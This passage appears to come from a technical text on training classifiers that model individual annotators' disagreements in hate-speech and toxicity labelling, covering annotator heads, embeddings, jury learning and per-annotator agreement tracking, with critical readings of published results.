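Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues compared the heads with three alternatives on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen annotators had labelled the posts as hate speech or not, with about three labels per post. To get a single label from the multi-annotator designs, they took a majority vote over all 18 predictions, including predictions for annotators who had never seen the post.

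| Design | F1 against the majority vote | F1 against each annotator's labels | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network trained on majority votes | 57.3 | – | 20.5 min |
| A separate network per annotator | 53.5 | 60.9 | 158.4 min |
| One shared layer with an output per annotator | 56.9 | 60.7 | 22.8 min |
| Annotator heads | 59.5 | 63.2 | 22.3 min |

The heads predicted the majority vote 2.2 points better than a network trained on it, with almost no extra computation. That gain needs some caution, because the designs in the last two rows can represent exactly the same predictions when there are two classes, yet their scores differ by 2.6 points. Details of the training procedure can therefore matter as much as the design. The heads also missed more of the posts that the majority called hateful, finding 60% instead of 69%, but they raised fewer false alarms. Of the posts they flagged,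 59% were hateful by the majority's standard, up from 50%.

When the heads disagree about a post, people are likely to disagree about it too. The variance of the heads' predicted labels tracked the annotators' actual disagreement better than the ordinary network's confidence did. This variance averaged 0.049 when the combined prediction was correct and 0.170 when it was wrong, so a platform could use it to decide which posts to send to a human moderator.

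### Annotator embeddings

A separate head for each of several thousand crowdworkers becomes expensive. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are What You Annotate*, instead represent each annotator by a learned vector, an annotator embedding, and feed it into one network together with the text. They also use an annotation embedding, which summarises the labels the person gave to other items. The network adds both to E_start, the vector for a marker at the beginning of the text that BERT uses for classification:

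E = E_start + α_a E_a + α_n E_n

E_a is the annotator embedding and E_n is the annotation embedding. The network computes each weight, α_a and α_n, from the text and the corresponding embedding, so an annotator's identity can matter more for some texts than for others. The loss is the cross-entropy for that annotator's label.

The method computes the annotation embedding by giving every label a vector and averaging the vectors of the labels that the person used. This embedding depends only on how often they chose each label, so someone who calls 120 sarcastic posts hateful gets the same one as someone who calls 120 other posts hateful instead. The annotation embedding can therefore capture how strict or lenient a person is, but the annotator embedding has to capture Cho's view of sarcasm.

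Deng and colleagues compared these versions with a network that receives only the text. That network is also trained on every individual label, but its prediction for a given text is the same for every annotator. The table shows accuracy on annotators' own labels for the five datasets with more than 50 annotators, using the smaller version of BERT.

| Dataset | Annotators | Text only | With annotator embedding | With annotation embedding | With both |
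|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 819 | 75.1% | 75.7% | 76.7% | 75.8% |
| Emotions in Reddit comments | 82 | 63.0% | 70.0% | 68.5% | 69.9% |
| Which of two texts is funnier | 1,059 | 54.3% | 58.2% | 56.7% | 53.9% |
| Inference from a text | 496 | 40.8% | 44.2% | 44.0% | 44.4% |
| Sentiment | 1,481 | 47.1% | 60.2% | 62.9% | 64.6% |

In one sentiment example, four annotators scored a sentence about age discrimination −1, 0, −2 and −2. The text-only network predicted −1 for all four, while the network with both embeddings predicted −1, 0, −1 and −2. Writing the annotator's ID number in front of the text made BERT less accurate on all five datasets.

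### Sharing data between annotators

Several recent designs let annotators with few labels borrow from others.

**Hypernetworks.** Ignatev, Paperno and Poesio (2025), in *Hypernetworks for Perspectivist Adaptation*, start from a language model and keep its weights fixed. For each annotator, they add a correction BA to the weights W of each layer they adapt, where B and A are narrow matrices. A second network, the hypernetwork, generates these matrices from the annotator's ID and the layer's number. Training adjusts only the hypernetwork, which has about 5.6 million parameters, compared with about 125 million for competing designs that retrain the whole model.

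| Dataset | Average F1 per annotator: majority vote | Average F1 per annotator: hypernetwork | F1 on pooled labels: majority vote | F1 on pooled labels: hypernetwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets, 334 annotators | 66.8 | 70.2 | 72.0 | 78.1 |
| Personally offensive tweets, 819 annotators | 68.6 | 73.8 | 72.0 | 76.2 |
| Irony, 74 annotators | 58.6 | 53.2 | 60.2 | 65.1 |

On irony, the two measures give opposite results, possibly because the hypernetwork learned how often each person sees irony but not in which posts. If it always answers "not ironic" for someone who rarely sees irony, it will match most of that person's labels, which helps the pooled score. But it will find none of the posts that person considers ironic, so their individual F1 will be low. On a fourth dataset, with only six annotators, Ignatev and colleagues found that the hypernetwork's pooled F1 was 58.3, below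 the 64.6 for majority vote, although the hypernetwork's score varied widely between runs.

**Clusters of annotators.** Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, group people who label alike and give each group a head:

1. Compute Cohen's kappa for every pair of annotators on the items that both labelled.
2. Treat 1 − κ as the distance between them and sort the annotators into clusters, usually three.
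3. Take the majority label within each cluster, with an extra annotator to break ties.
4. Train one head per cluster and combine the heads' predictions by majority vote.

They collected 40 datasets in 18 languages on sentiment, emotion and hate speech. They used clustering on 15 of these, because in the others nearly every annotator had labelled every item. Across these 15, the average F1 score against the majority vote was 52.7 for a network trained on majority votes, 57.2 for individual heads and 64.1 for cluster heads.

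Part of this gain probably comes from failed training runs. In the Mozambican Portuguese data, 66% of the texts are neutral, so a network that always predicted "neutral" would score 26.5, exactly the reported score for majority vote. The 23.5 for Nigerian Pidgin is also what a network would score by nearly always predicting the most common class. Without these two datasets, the averages are 56.9, 61.5 and 64.3, and the advantage of clusters over individual heads falls from 6.9 points to 2.8.

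Clustering also changes who wins the final vote, because each cluster gets one vote regardless of its size. Suppose nine of eleven annotators form one cluster and the other two share Cho's view. Those two outvote the nine if they are in separate clusters, but lose if they are in the same one.

**Demographic experts.** Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, use a mixture of experts, a network with several specialised subnetworks. The input joins three vectors: one for the text, one for the annotator and one for the annotator's demographic attributes. A small gate scores the experts and sends the input to the best two or three:

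h = Σ p_j f_j(x)

Here f_j(x) is the output of expert j and p_j is the gate's weight for it. A final layer turns h into the person's predicted rating. Extra loss terms encourage the experts to learn different things and prevent a few from handling nearly every input.

Xu and colleagues compared this model with five others, including annotator embeddings and a network that predicts only the average rating. On a large dataset of toxic comments, their model had the lowest error for every demographic group. It also did well on two other datasets with much disagreement, one of offensive comments and one of conversations between doctors and patients. A fine-tuned language model was better at predicting safety ratings of chatbot conversations, where demographic attributes were weak predictors of people's ratings.

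### From many predictions to one

All these networks can produce different answers for different people, but a platform usually has to keep or remove a post for everyone. The simplest way to reach a single decision is to average the predicted probabilities. If the heads for Ann, Ben and Cho predict their labels perfectly, the average for a sarcastic post is (0 + 0 + 1)/3 = 1/3, so the network classes it as "not hateful". Its answer still differs from Cho's label on all 120 sarcastic posts.

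Averaging heads gives a different result from soft-label training when annotators label different numbers of posts. When Cho labelled every post and Ann and Ben only 40% each, a network trained on the individual labels predicted 0.56 for the sarcastic posts. With heads, the average is still 1/3, because each person has one head however many posts they labelled.

Averaging probabilities and counting votes can also give different results. If two heads give a post a 0.4 probability of being hateful and the third gives it 0.9, the average is 0.57 and the post is labelled hateful. A majority vote would label it harmless, two to one.

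The developer can instead choose a panel and decide how many seats each person, or kind of person, gets. For a panel of twelve seats divided among Ann, Ben and Cho, the next table shows how often the result matches each of them on the 200 contested posts.

| Seats for Ann, Ben and Cho | Average for sarcastic posts | Agreement with Ann | Agreement with Ben | Agreement with Cho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
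| 4, 4, 4 | 0.33 | 85% | 75% | 40% |
| 3, 7, 2 | 0.17 | 60% | 100% | 15% |
| 2, 3, 7 | 0.58 | 25% | 15% | 100% |

All three rows use the same network and training labels. The developer can move from one row to another without retraining, and nobody's opinion has to change. A person who loses seats still has some influence, because their labels helped to train the layers that all the heads share.

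### Jury learning

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, built a system around this choice. An operator, such as the moderator of an online community, fills twelve seats by specifying who should sit in them, for example six women and six men, or a Black woman in a particular seat. The system then decides about a comment in four steps:

1. Draw annotators from the dataset who fit the specified seats.
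2. Predict how each of them would rate the comment.
3. Average the twelve predicted ratings to get that jury's verdict.
4. Repeat with many other juries of the same composition and take the median verdict.

Repeating the draw shows how much the result depends on which individuals are picked. The system might report that 85% of juries with this composition would call the comment toxic.

The predictions come from a network that combines a language model's description of the comment with embeddings for the annotator and for each group the annotator belongs to. Gordon and colleagues trained it on 107,620 social-media comments, with five ratings each from a pool of 17,280 people. The ratings ran from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic), and the loss was the squared difference between the predicted and actual rating.

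They measured the average distance between predicted and actual ratings on 5,000 new comments. A standard classifier was off by 0.90 points, a version given only each person's groups by 0.81, and the full network by 0.61. The standard classifier was much less accurate for some groups than others, with an error of 1.12 for Black annotators and 0.83 for Asian annotators. The full network reduced these errors to 0.65 and 0.62. For 550 comments that ten people had rated, it predicted the average of those ten ratings with an error of 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the standard classifier.

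An operator can also ask how a jury would have to change to reverse its verdict. The system looks for the smallest change in how seats are divided among groups that moves the average rating across the threshold. Suppose members of one group would rate a comment 0.6 on average, members of another would rate it 2.0, and a jury average above 1 counts as toxic. A jury with nine members of the first group and three of the second averages 0.95. Moving one seat to the second group raises the average to 1.07, which changes the verdict to toxic.

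The researchers recruited 18 moderators from Discord and Reddit to see which juries people would choose, and analysed the choices of 16. The annotators of an average comment in the dataset were 74% white. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as juries matching the dataset's composition. These juries changed 14% of the classifications compared with a standard classifier. Some of the changes may come from the different network rather than the different jurors. Testing a jury with the dataset's composition would have separated the two effects.

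### Few labels, and annotators the network has never seen

A head needs enough labels to learn from. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues found this with the Reddit emotion data, where some of the 82 annotators had no positive examples of an emotion in the training set. When all 82 annotators were included, the heads scored higher than majority-vote training on two of six emotions. When only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 labels were included, the heads scored higher on four, though the ranges of scores largely overlapped. Developers often leave out or pool people with few labels, as with the HateXplain network's minimum of 50 posts, so the people whose views are hardest to learn have no prediction of their own.

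In *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) tested heads on two datasets with thousands of annotators. On average, each annotator supplied only about ten training labels in one dataset and seven in the other. They compared the heads with networks that received a combination of attributes such as education, politics, age, gender, race and sexuality. The best of these networks moves the vectors of annotators who agree closer together and those of annotators who disagree further apart.

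| Method | F1 for hate speech | F1 for toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.415 | 0.486 |
| Annotator heads | 0.608 | 0.543 |
| List of attributes | 0.687 | 0.616 |
| Attributes with trained vectors | 0.725 | 0.645 |

With so few labels per person, attributes were clearly more useful than separate heads. The comparison does not include annotator embeddings, which also share most of the network across annotators.

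A network has no head or trained embedding for someone who has never labelled anything. Deng and colleagues repeated their experiment with different annotators in the training and test sets, and the embeddings no longer helped. On sentiment, using both embeddings together raised accuracy by 17.5 points for known annotators but lowered it from 43.9% to 37.9% for new ones. Most of a platform's users are new in this sense. Unless they label some posts themselves, the network can only predict their labels as if they resembled people in its data.

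### Whether demographic facts add anything

Demographic attributes might fill this gap if people with the same background label similarly. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Demographics* on five datasets with 147,297 labels from 2,614 annotators. They fine-tuned Llama 3, an open language model from Meta, to predict each person's label. The input was either the text alone or the text with the annotator's age, gender, race and education, with an ID number, or with both.

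For annotators who also appeared in the training data, demographic attributes improved the predictions slightly. ID numbers, which let the network learn from each person's own labels, improved them much more, and adding attributes to the ID made no substantial difference. For new annotators, neither attributes nor ID numbers gave a useful improvement over the text alone.

Attributes may have helped with known annotators because some combinations of attributes identify a single person. Orlikowski and colleagues found that the improvement was largest for people whose combination of four attributes was unique in the test set, with no consistent gain for people whose combination was common. If only one annotator in the data is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her as well as an ID number would, and the network could learn her habits from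 it without learning anything about Hispanic women in general.

The same explanation may apply to Zhang and Çöltekin's results. They used seven or eight attributes, which identify a unique person more often than four do, and most of their test annotators had also supplied training labels. The attributes may therefore have worked partly as annotator IDs, although similar people could share the same one.

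Other results suggest that demographics sometimes matter more. In Gordon and colleagues' experiment, group membership alone reduced the error from 0.90 to 0.81, about a third of the full improvement, although combinations of groups could also have identified individual annotators. Xu and colleagues' demographic experts did best on toxic comments, where only 40% of annotators appeared in both the training and test data. One would expect demographics to help most when so few annotators overlap, but the model also used annotator embeddings, and the comparison does not isolate the attributes' contribution. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a 2023 study led by Eve Fleisig in which demographic attributes worked better than ID numbers.

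In a jury, then, the individuals who fill the seats matter as well as the seats' descriptions. Gordon and colleagues' system predicts how real annotators would vote using their own rating histories, so two jurors in seats with the same description can vote differently. Orlikowski and colleagues' results suggest that predicting how "a woman aged 40 to 44" would rate a comment would reveal little about how any particular woman of that age would rate it.

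### Who should choose the panel

Choosing the panel is a value judgement. The data don't determine whether Cho should have four seats or seven, and a developer who picks seven has decided that sarcastic attacks on groups count as hateful. A critic could object that this puts the developer's politics into what should be a technical system.

Gordon and colleagues reply that anyone who uses majority vote makes the same kind of judgement without saying so. Their standard classifier had an implicit jury, which was 74% white because of who had signed up to label comments. Nobody had argued that this was the right composition for any particular community. Gordon and colleagues argue that if the choice is unavoidable, the people who build the classifier should make it explicitly and take responsibility for it. They also suggest that a community could agree on its jury.

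The reply shows that majority vote is not neutral, but it does not show that any particular panel is legitimate. The jurors never see the comment, and their "votes" are predictions that could be wrong. Taking the median over many juries protects against errors in predicting a few jurors, but not against an error that affects most of them. A panel is also the wrong tool for deciding whether a post breaks a platform's written policy, since the answer depends on the policy's terms.

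Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues warn that a developer who reweights the heads to predict the majority vote more accurately may discard the heads that disagree with the majority most. That could marginalise dissenters even more than majority voting does. They also raise a privacy concern, because a head trained on one person's labels is a model of that person's views on sensitive subjects.

Explicit control over the jury's composition also makes manipulation easier. An operator who wants a certain comment removed can search for the smallest change to the jury that would remove it, then present the result as the jury's verdict. This would be harder if the operator fixed and published the composition before seeing any verdicts.

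## Measuring agreement with each annotator during and after training

Whichever training method a developer uses, they can check whether the trained network gives the sarcastic posts Ann's label or Cho's. A single check at the end doesn't show how the network came to give that label. It may have matched Ann's labels from the first epoch, or it may match Cho's only because it memorised them late in training. Recording its agreement with each annotator at every checkpoint helps to tell these cases apart. The record still doesn't show whose labels caused the result, because a network can agree with an annotator whose labels didn't influence it.

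### A procedure for tracking agreement

1. Before training, set aside a random sample of posts with all their labels, and note which posts are contested. Do not use this sample to choose a checkpoint.
2. Save a checkpoint before training starts, several during the first epoch, and one after each later epoch.
3. At each checkpoint, compute the network's agreement and loss for each annotator, separately for contested training posts and contested held-out posts.
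4. Correct the agreement for chance.
5. Compare it with the majority vote's agreement, and with the agreement after shuffling the annotators' names.
6. Put intervals on the curves and on the differences between annotators.

If the developer sets aside a representative 200 of the 1,000 posts, the sample will contain 40 contested posts: 24 sarcastic remarks, 10 posts that quote a slur and 6 insults aimed at politicians.

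The developer has to split the data by post. If the developer held out only Cho's label for a sarcastic post and trained on Ann's, the network would be tested on text it had already been trained on with the opposite label. For the same reason, reposts and near-copies should stay on the same side of the split as the original.

The loss for annotator a at checkpoint t is

loss_a(t) = −(1/n_a) Σ log p_t(y_ia)

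where p_t(y_ia) is the probability that the checkpoint gives to the annotator's label for item i. Loss can reveal changes that agreement misses, because agreement changes only when a probability crosses 0.5. If the predicted probability that the sarcastic posts are hateful falls from 0.45 to 0.05, the network agrees with Ann on all of them and with Cho on none, both before and after. But Ann's loss on these posts falls from 0.60 to 0.05, while Cho's rises from 0.80 to 3.00.

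Raw agreement can be high by chance. An untrained network may call every post "not hateful", and it then matches 70% of the labels of an annotator who says "not hateful" 70% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement and is 0 here. Kappa should be computed on all the held-out posts, because an annotator may have used only one label on the contested ones, and kappa is then 0 for any network that uses both labels. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) notes that kappa can also be low despite high agreement when one label is rare, so it is best to plot raw agreement next to it.

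A network that matches Ann, Ben and Cho on 85%, 75% and 40% of the held-out contested posts may have learned to predict the majority vote. One that matches Cho on 60% has moved towards Cho's judgements. With two classes and three annotators, any label for a contested post matches one or two of them. A network with a single output therefore averages at most 66.7% agreement across the three, and reaches that only by predicting the majority vote on every contested post.

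**Shuffled names.** For each contested post, the developer assigns the three labels to the three names at random, recomputes the agreement, and repeats this a thousand times. If the network follows the majority, each annotator's shuffled agreement averages 66.7%, and with 40 posts about 95% of the results lie between 52% and 80%. Ann's 85% and Cho's 40% fall outside this range, but Ben's 75% does not. The network's agreement therefore depends on whether the labels are Ann's or Cho's, though perhaps only because Ann dissents from the majority less often, which the majority baseline helps to check.

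The developer should also test a network with annotator heads by shuffling the annotators' names in the training data and retraining. If the retrained heads predict the real annotators' held-out labels as well as the original heads did, the original heads had not learned anything specific to each person.

The bootstrap is the usual way to compute a 95% interval for each annotator's agreement. The developer draws 40 posts at random from the 40 contested ones, allowing repeats, and recomputes every annotator's agreement. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of an annotator's results form the interval. Using the same draws for all annotators also gives an interval for the difference between any two of them. The 45-point gap between Ann and Cho has an interval of roughly 22 to 68 points with 40 contested posts, and roughly 35 to 55 with 200.

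Bazaid and Zubiaga used 2,000 such draws for their Arabic comments and note that the intervals leave out variation between training runs. Including that variation requires training the network several times. Deciding in advance which checkpoints and annotators to compare also helps, because ten checkpoints and nine annotators give 90 agreement figures, and a few will look unusual by chance.

### Adopting a standard or memorising labels

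A network can match an annotator's training labels by learning a rule that also applies to new posts or by memorizing the label of each post. Measuring agreement on held-out posts distinguishes the two, because the network has no memorized labels for those posts.

Suppose a network has a head for Cho and trains until it fits every label. The next table shows, for two idealised cases, how often this head would match Cho on the posts where Cho dissents.

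| Cho's 120 dissents | Training posts | Held-out posts |
|---|---|---|
| All on sarcastic posts | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong clicks on random posts | 100% | close to 0% |

The training column alone doesn't show whether the head has learned Cho's standard, as in the first case, or memorised Cho's slips, as in the second. In the second case, on new posts, the head predicts the label Cho usually gives.

Real networks fall in between, and most do slightly worse on held-out posts even when nobody disagrees. The drop in agreement from training to held-out posts on uncontested posts roughly shows how much of the drop on contested posts is ordinary overfitting. If agreement with Cho drops by 5 points on uncontested posts and by 40 on the posts where Cho dissents, the network has probably memorised many of those dissents.

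Training agreement is even less informative for a network trained on majority votes. Once the network fits every training label, it matches each annotator exactly as often as the majority vote does, whether it has learned to recognise sarcasm or memorised each post.

### What happens over the course of training

Networks usually learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions. Sheng Liu and colleagues studied this in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020), using a standard set of small photographs with 40% of the labels changed at random. For each mislabelled photograph, they recorded whether the network predicted the true class, the wrong label, or some other class. Such networks tend to predict the true class early in training and reproduce the wrong label later.

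The network fits the correctly labelled examples first and the exceptions later because of the slope of the loss. Each example affects the network in proportion to p − y, the difference between the predicted probability and the label. At first the correctly labelled examples dominate because they push the network in the same direction. Once the network gives hateful-looking posts a probability of 0.95, the size of p − y is 0.05 for a post labelled "hateful" and 0.95 for a similar post labelled "not hateful". The second post then has 19 times the effect of the first, so the exceptions increasingly drive the remaining training.

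Liu and colleagues' remedy adds a term to the loss that penalises the network for moving away from its own earlier predictions. *Using Early-Learning Regularization to Classify Real-World Noisy Data* (2021) describes the aim as keeping the influence of correctly labelled examples large and stopping the mislabelled ones from dominating. The method assumes that the early predictions are closer to the truth. When annotators have different standards, the early predictions may just reflect the most common one, and the term could then stop the network from learning a minority's standard that takes longer to pick up.

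#### Confidence and disagreement

Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model*, found that a network tends to be more confident during training about posts on which annotators agreed more, even when it is trained on only one aggregated label per post. They trained networks for five epochs on three datasets of offensive or hateful posts, and measured confidence as the average probability that the network gave to a post's aggregated label across the epochs. The correlations between this confidence and the share of annotators who chose the majority label were 0.44, 0.37 and 0.45, so agreement accounts for roughly 14% to 20% of the variation in confidence.

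A likely explanation is that similar posts went to different annotators. The three datasets had between 307 and 7,912 annotators, with two to five labels per post on average. If people are divided over some kind of post, the majority label on each example will depend on who happened to label it. Similar posts will then have conflicting labels, and the network will learn to predict an intermediate probability for them.

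This reasoning also suggests that high confidence doesn't rule out disagreement, although low confidence is a clue to it. In the majority votes of Ann, Ben and Cho, the labels for the sarcastic posts don't conflict, so a network trained on those votes can become fully confident about these posts even though the annotators disagree on every one.

Anand and colleagues also trained a network that receives the annotator's identity along with the post. On posts where the first network's confidence in the aggregated label was below 0.5, the second network was more confident in the minority's labels than in the majority's. They take this as evidence that the second network learned something from labels that majority voting discards.

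The selection of posts accounts for some of this reversal. With two classes, a network that gives the majority label a probability below 0.5 gives the minority label one above 0.5, so the wording of these posts already pointed towards the minority's answer. The second network had also trained on these minority labels, so it may have memorised some of them. Measuring its confidence in the labels of held-out posts would help show whether it had. In the dataset with 7,912 annotators, who gave about 17 labels each, the network confidently learned only one label for more than 75% of the contested posts.

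#### Loss across checkpoints

Keeping all the checkpoints can reveal more than the last one. Alwis, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Knows Best*, searched for wrong labels in videos of surgery and everyday cooking tasks. They trained a network on one set of videos, saved a checkpoint after each of 200 epochs, and used every checkpoint to score the labels of other videos. A label's score is its average loss:

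CSL = (1/E) Σ loss at checkpoint e

CSL stands for cumulative sample loss, and E is the number of checkpoints. The score measures how consistently the network's predictions disagree with the label at different stages of learning. A high score cannot mean that the network was slow to memorise the label, because it never trains on the videos being checked.

The researchers added errors to the surgical videos by relabelling whole segments or swapping the order of two phases. The table shows the chance that a wrong label scores higher than a correct one, which would be 50% for random guessing.

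| Errors in surgical videos | Loss at the last checkpoint | Average over all checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 81.8% | 92.0% |
| Phases in the wrong order | 44.6% | 78.5% |

Alwis and colleagues suggest that a fully trained network can become too confident to reveal subtle mismatches. The result also depended on the information available to the network. A network that processed single frames scored 98.4% on wrong labels but 48.1% on phases in the wrong order, because each frame still matched its label.

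The method can be applied to annotators by averaging each person's held-out loss over the checkpoints. A high average for Cho would mean that the network's predictions differed from Cho's labels throughout training. Cho could still be right, because rare or ambiguous material can also produce a high loss, as Alwis and colleagues warn. The network may also be unable to recognise sarcasm, just as the single-frame network could not recognise order. The full loss curves are still necessary because an average hides changes over time. If the network's predictions first match Ann's labels and later match Cho's, both annotators may have the same average loss.

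### Three ways of training on HateXplain

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* also reports how trained networks classify the contested posts in HateXplain, whose classes are hate speech, offensive and normal. The researchers fine-tuned one BERT network on the majority votes and another on the soft labels. A third BERT network had 106 annotator heads, whose predicted probabilities they averaged to get a single answer. They trained each network for three epochs and scored it against the majority vote on about 1,900 test posts.

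| | Majority vote | Soft labels | Averaged heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy on contested posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Gap in percentage points | 22.2 | 22.5 | 28.1 |
| Contested posts where the prediction matches the outvoted annotator | 29.1% | 30.8% | 30.7% |

Overall accuracy was about 69% for every network, so it doesn't show these gaps. On about 43% of the contested posts, annotators were split between "hate speech" and "offensive", and nobody chose "normal". The averaged heads did especially badly on contested posts that the majority called offensive. They got 24.5% of these right, while the network trained on majority votes got 45.4%.

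The study concludes that no change to the training method solves the problem and that annotation has to change, for example by replacing the three classes with a graded scale of harm. It describes all three networks as strongly aligned with the majority and reports that roughly 70% of their predictions on contested posts match the majority label. But its accuracy figures show that only 54% to 58% do. The 70% seems to include every prediction that did not match the outvoted annotator, even the 12% to 15% that matched no annotator.

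Among the predictions that matched at least one annotator, 64% to 67% matched the majority. Copying a randomly chosen annotator's label would give almost the same result, because two of the three annotators on a two-to-one post are in the majority.

The accuracy gap is also hard to interpret, because the score counts every match with an outvoted annotator as an error. A randomly chosen annotator would score 100% on unanimous posts and 66.7% on two-to-one posts. This 33-point gap is larger than that of any of the networks, but it would not mean that the annotator had failed at the task. A network that perfectly predicted an annotator who was outvoted more often than average would have an even larger gap.

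Scoring the annotator heads by their average removes the differences they exist to capture. The study acknowledges that averaging can hide minority views even if individual heads have learned them. Only three of the 106 annotators labelled each test post, so the score compares a prediction for the whole group with the labels of those three. A direct test would compare each head with its own annotator's labels on held-out contested posts, but the study does not report one.

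When the averaged heads made mistakes on posts disputed between "hate speech" and "offensive", their average confidence was 0.50, compared with 0.71 for majority-vote training. The study presents this lower confidence as appropriate uncertainty, but it is partly a result of averaging. If half the heads give "hate speech" a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, the average is 0.5 even though every head is confident.

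Gordon and other colleagues raised the general problem with such scores in 2021, a year before they published jury learning. According to *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, their "disagreement deconvolution" shows that standard metrics overstate performance on subjective tasks because they compare predictions with aggregated labels instead of individual annotators' labels. A network that reproduces the majority vote of Ann, Ben and Cho scores 100% against the majority labels, but its average agreement with the three people is 93.3%, and only 66.7% on contested posts. Scoring against the majority also counts a prediction as wrong when it matches a dissenter's label instead.

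### Annotators who often disagree with others

Predicting individual annotators avoids this scoring problem, but the predictions may still be worse for some annotators than for others. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets. The algorithms ranged from simple averages to annotator heads and methods from recommender systems, which use other users' ratings to predict how a user would rate a film.

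For each annotator, the researchers calculated a disagreement score from the training labels. It is the average share of the other annotators of a text who gave it a different label. For our three annotators, the scores would be 11.5% for Ann, 12.5% for Ben and 16% for Cho. They also calculated sparsity, the share of a dataset's texts that the annotator did not label. They then fitted this equation:

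error = α + β_D × disagreement + β_S × sparsity + γ × log(1 + test labels) + remainder

The error is the mean squared difference between predicted and actual ratings, divided by the square of the rating scale's range. Each combination of algorithm and dataset has its own α, so the equation describes differences between people within the same dataset. The other quantities are measured in standard deviations from that dataset's average.

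| | Coefficient | 95% interval | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 0.025 | 0.016 to 0.033 | 0.00000002 |
| Sparsity | 0.001 | −0.001 to 0.003 | 0.158 |

The algorithm's error is 0.025 higher for an annotator whose disagreement score is one standard deviation higher. If the task has two labels and the algorithm predicts one of them outright, this means 2.5 more wrong predictions per 100. The result did not depend on any one family of algorithms, and it held when the researchers resampled the 16 families of datasets 10,000 times.

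The finding fits the concern that even methods designed to model annotators separately work less well for people with unusual opinions. But careless annotators also disagree with others often, and no algorithm can predict their random mistakes. The disagreement score does not distinguish them from annotators with a consistent minority view. Asking annotators to label some items twice would help to distinguish the two groups.

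The lack of a significant link with sparsity is more surprising, because Anand and colleagues, for example, attribute their network's difficulty in the dataset with about 17 labels per person to a shortage of labels. The way Lowmanstone and colleagues weighted the data may partly explain this. The test set contains only 5% of all labels, so someone who gave 20 labels has about one in it. Each person counts in proportion to their number of test labels, so the estimate mostly describes people who labelled a lot.

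The researchers also held out individual labels instead of whole texts. Each text in the test set had at least one label in the training data, so an algorithm could often predict a missing label from other people's labels for the same text. A person's own labels therefore probably matter less than they would for new texts. Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that people who withhold data are unlikely to get much worse predictions, but they caution that they did not test this by removing anyone's data.

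### Agreement with each annotator of the Arabic comments

Bazaid and Zubiaga report how well finished networks agree with individual annotators, which the HateXplain study does not. They fine-tuned two Arabic language models, MARBERT and AraBERT, on the majority votes, and also asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra to classify the comments. The fine-tuned networks and GPT-5.6 Terra disagreed with the majority vote on 30% to 45% of contested comments, compared with 9% to 23% of unanimous ones. Bazaid and Zubiaga point out that a randomly chosen annotator would disagree with the majority on a third of the contested comments.

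The next table gives their results for six annotators, each on the test comments in their own dialect.

| Annotator | Share they labelled sexist | Agreement with AraBERT | Agreement with GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi 1 | 46.9% | 74.3% | 72.8% |
| Saudi 2 | 46.2% | 75.4% | 80.1% |
| Saudi 3 | 36.9% | 72.3% | 73.5% |
| Moroccan 1 | 34.8% | 75.5% | 73.1% |
| Moroccan 2 | 53.3% | 76.3% | 83.0% |
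| Moroccan 3 | 54.0% | 75.3% | 84.5% |

In this case, training AraBERT on majority votes produced a model that agreed about equally with all three Moroccan annotators, although one of them used the label "sexist" far less often than the other two. These figures cover all the test comments, so agreement could still differ more on the comments the annotators disagreed about.

An overall average can hide opposite effects on contested and unanimous comments. Bazaid and Zubiaga measured the distance between a model's prediction and the annotators' votes as twice the difference between the predicted probability of "sexist" and the share of annotators who chose it. When they trained AraBERT on all three dialects, replacing majority votes with soft labels reduced this distance by 0.214 on contested comments and increased it by 0.078 on unanimous ones. Overall, the distance fell by 0.011, with an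 interval that included zero.

None of the networks' predictions reliably separated contested comments from unanimous ones. When the researchers ranked comments by how close the predicted probability was to 0.5, a contested comment ranked above a unanimous one 58% to 67% of the time. For a simple classifier based on word frequencies, the figure was 59% to 60%. The link is weaker than Anand and colleagues' results would suggest, partly because the two studies measured different things. Anand and colleagues measured confidence in the majority's label, which is low when a network assigns a high probability to the opposite label. In the Arabic study, such a prediction doesn't count as uncertain. The Arabic study also had the same three people label every comment in a dialect, so their majority votes were probably more consistent across comments than those of a changing crowd.

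### Language models that never saw the annotators' labels

GPT-5.6 Terra was not trained on the dataset, but its instructions included the annotators' definition of sexism and a few labelled examples. Its agreement with the Moroccan annotators ranged from 73.1% to 84.5%, and much of this gap comes from how often each annotator used the label "sexist". On every test set, GPT-5.6 Terra called at least 1.14 times as many comments sexist as the majority did, so it called at least 56% of the Moroccan comments sexist. One annotator called only 34.8% of them sexist. The model could therefore have agreed with that annotator on at most about 79% of comments, and it agreed on 73.1%.

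In the Saudi results, the first two annotators labelled almost the same share of comments sexist, yet GPT-5.6 Terra agreed with the second on 33 more of the 452 test comments. The gap must therefore come from which comments each of them called sexist. Even if the two had disagreed on every contested comment in the test set, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, though they are one of several pairs that could have stood out.

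Sometimes the model's label matched none of the annotators' labels. Bazaid and Zubiaga examined 89 comments that GPT-5.6 Terra flagged as sexist but that most annotators and both fine-tuned networks labelled "not sexist". Of these, 35 gave women religious advice or told them to dress or behave modestly, and all three annotators had labelled 23 of the 35 "not sexist".

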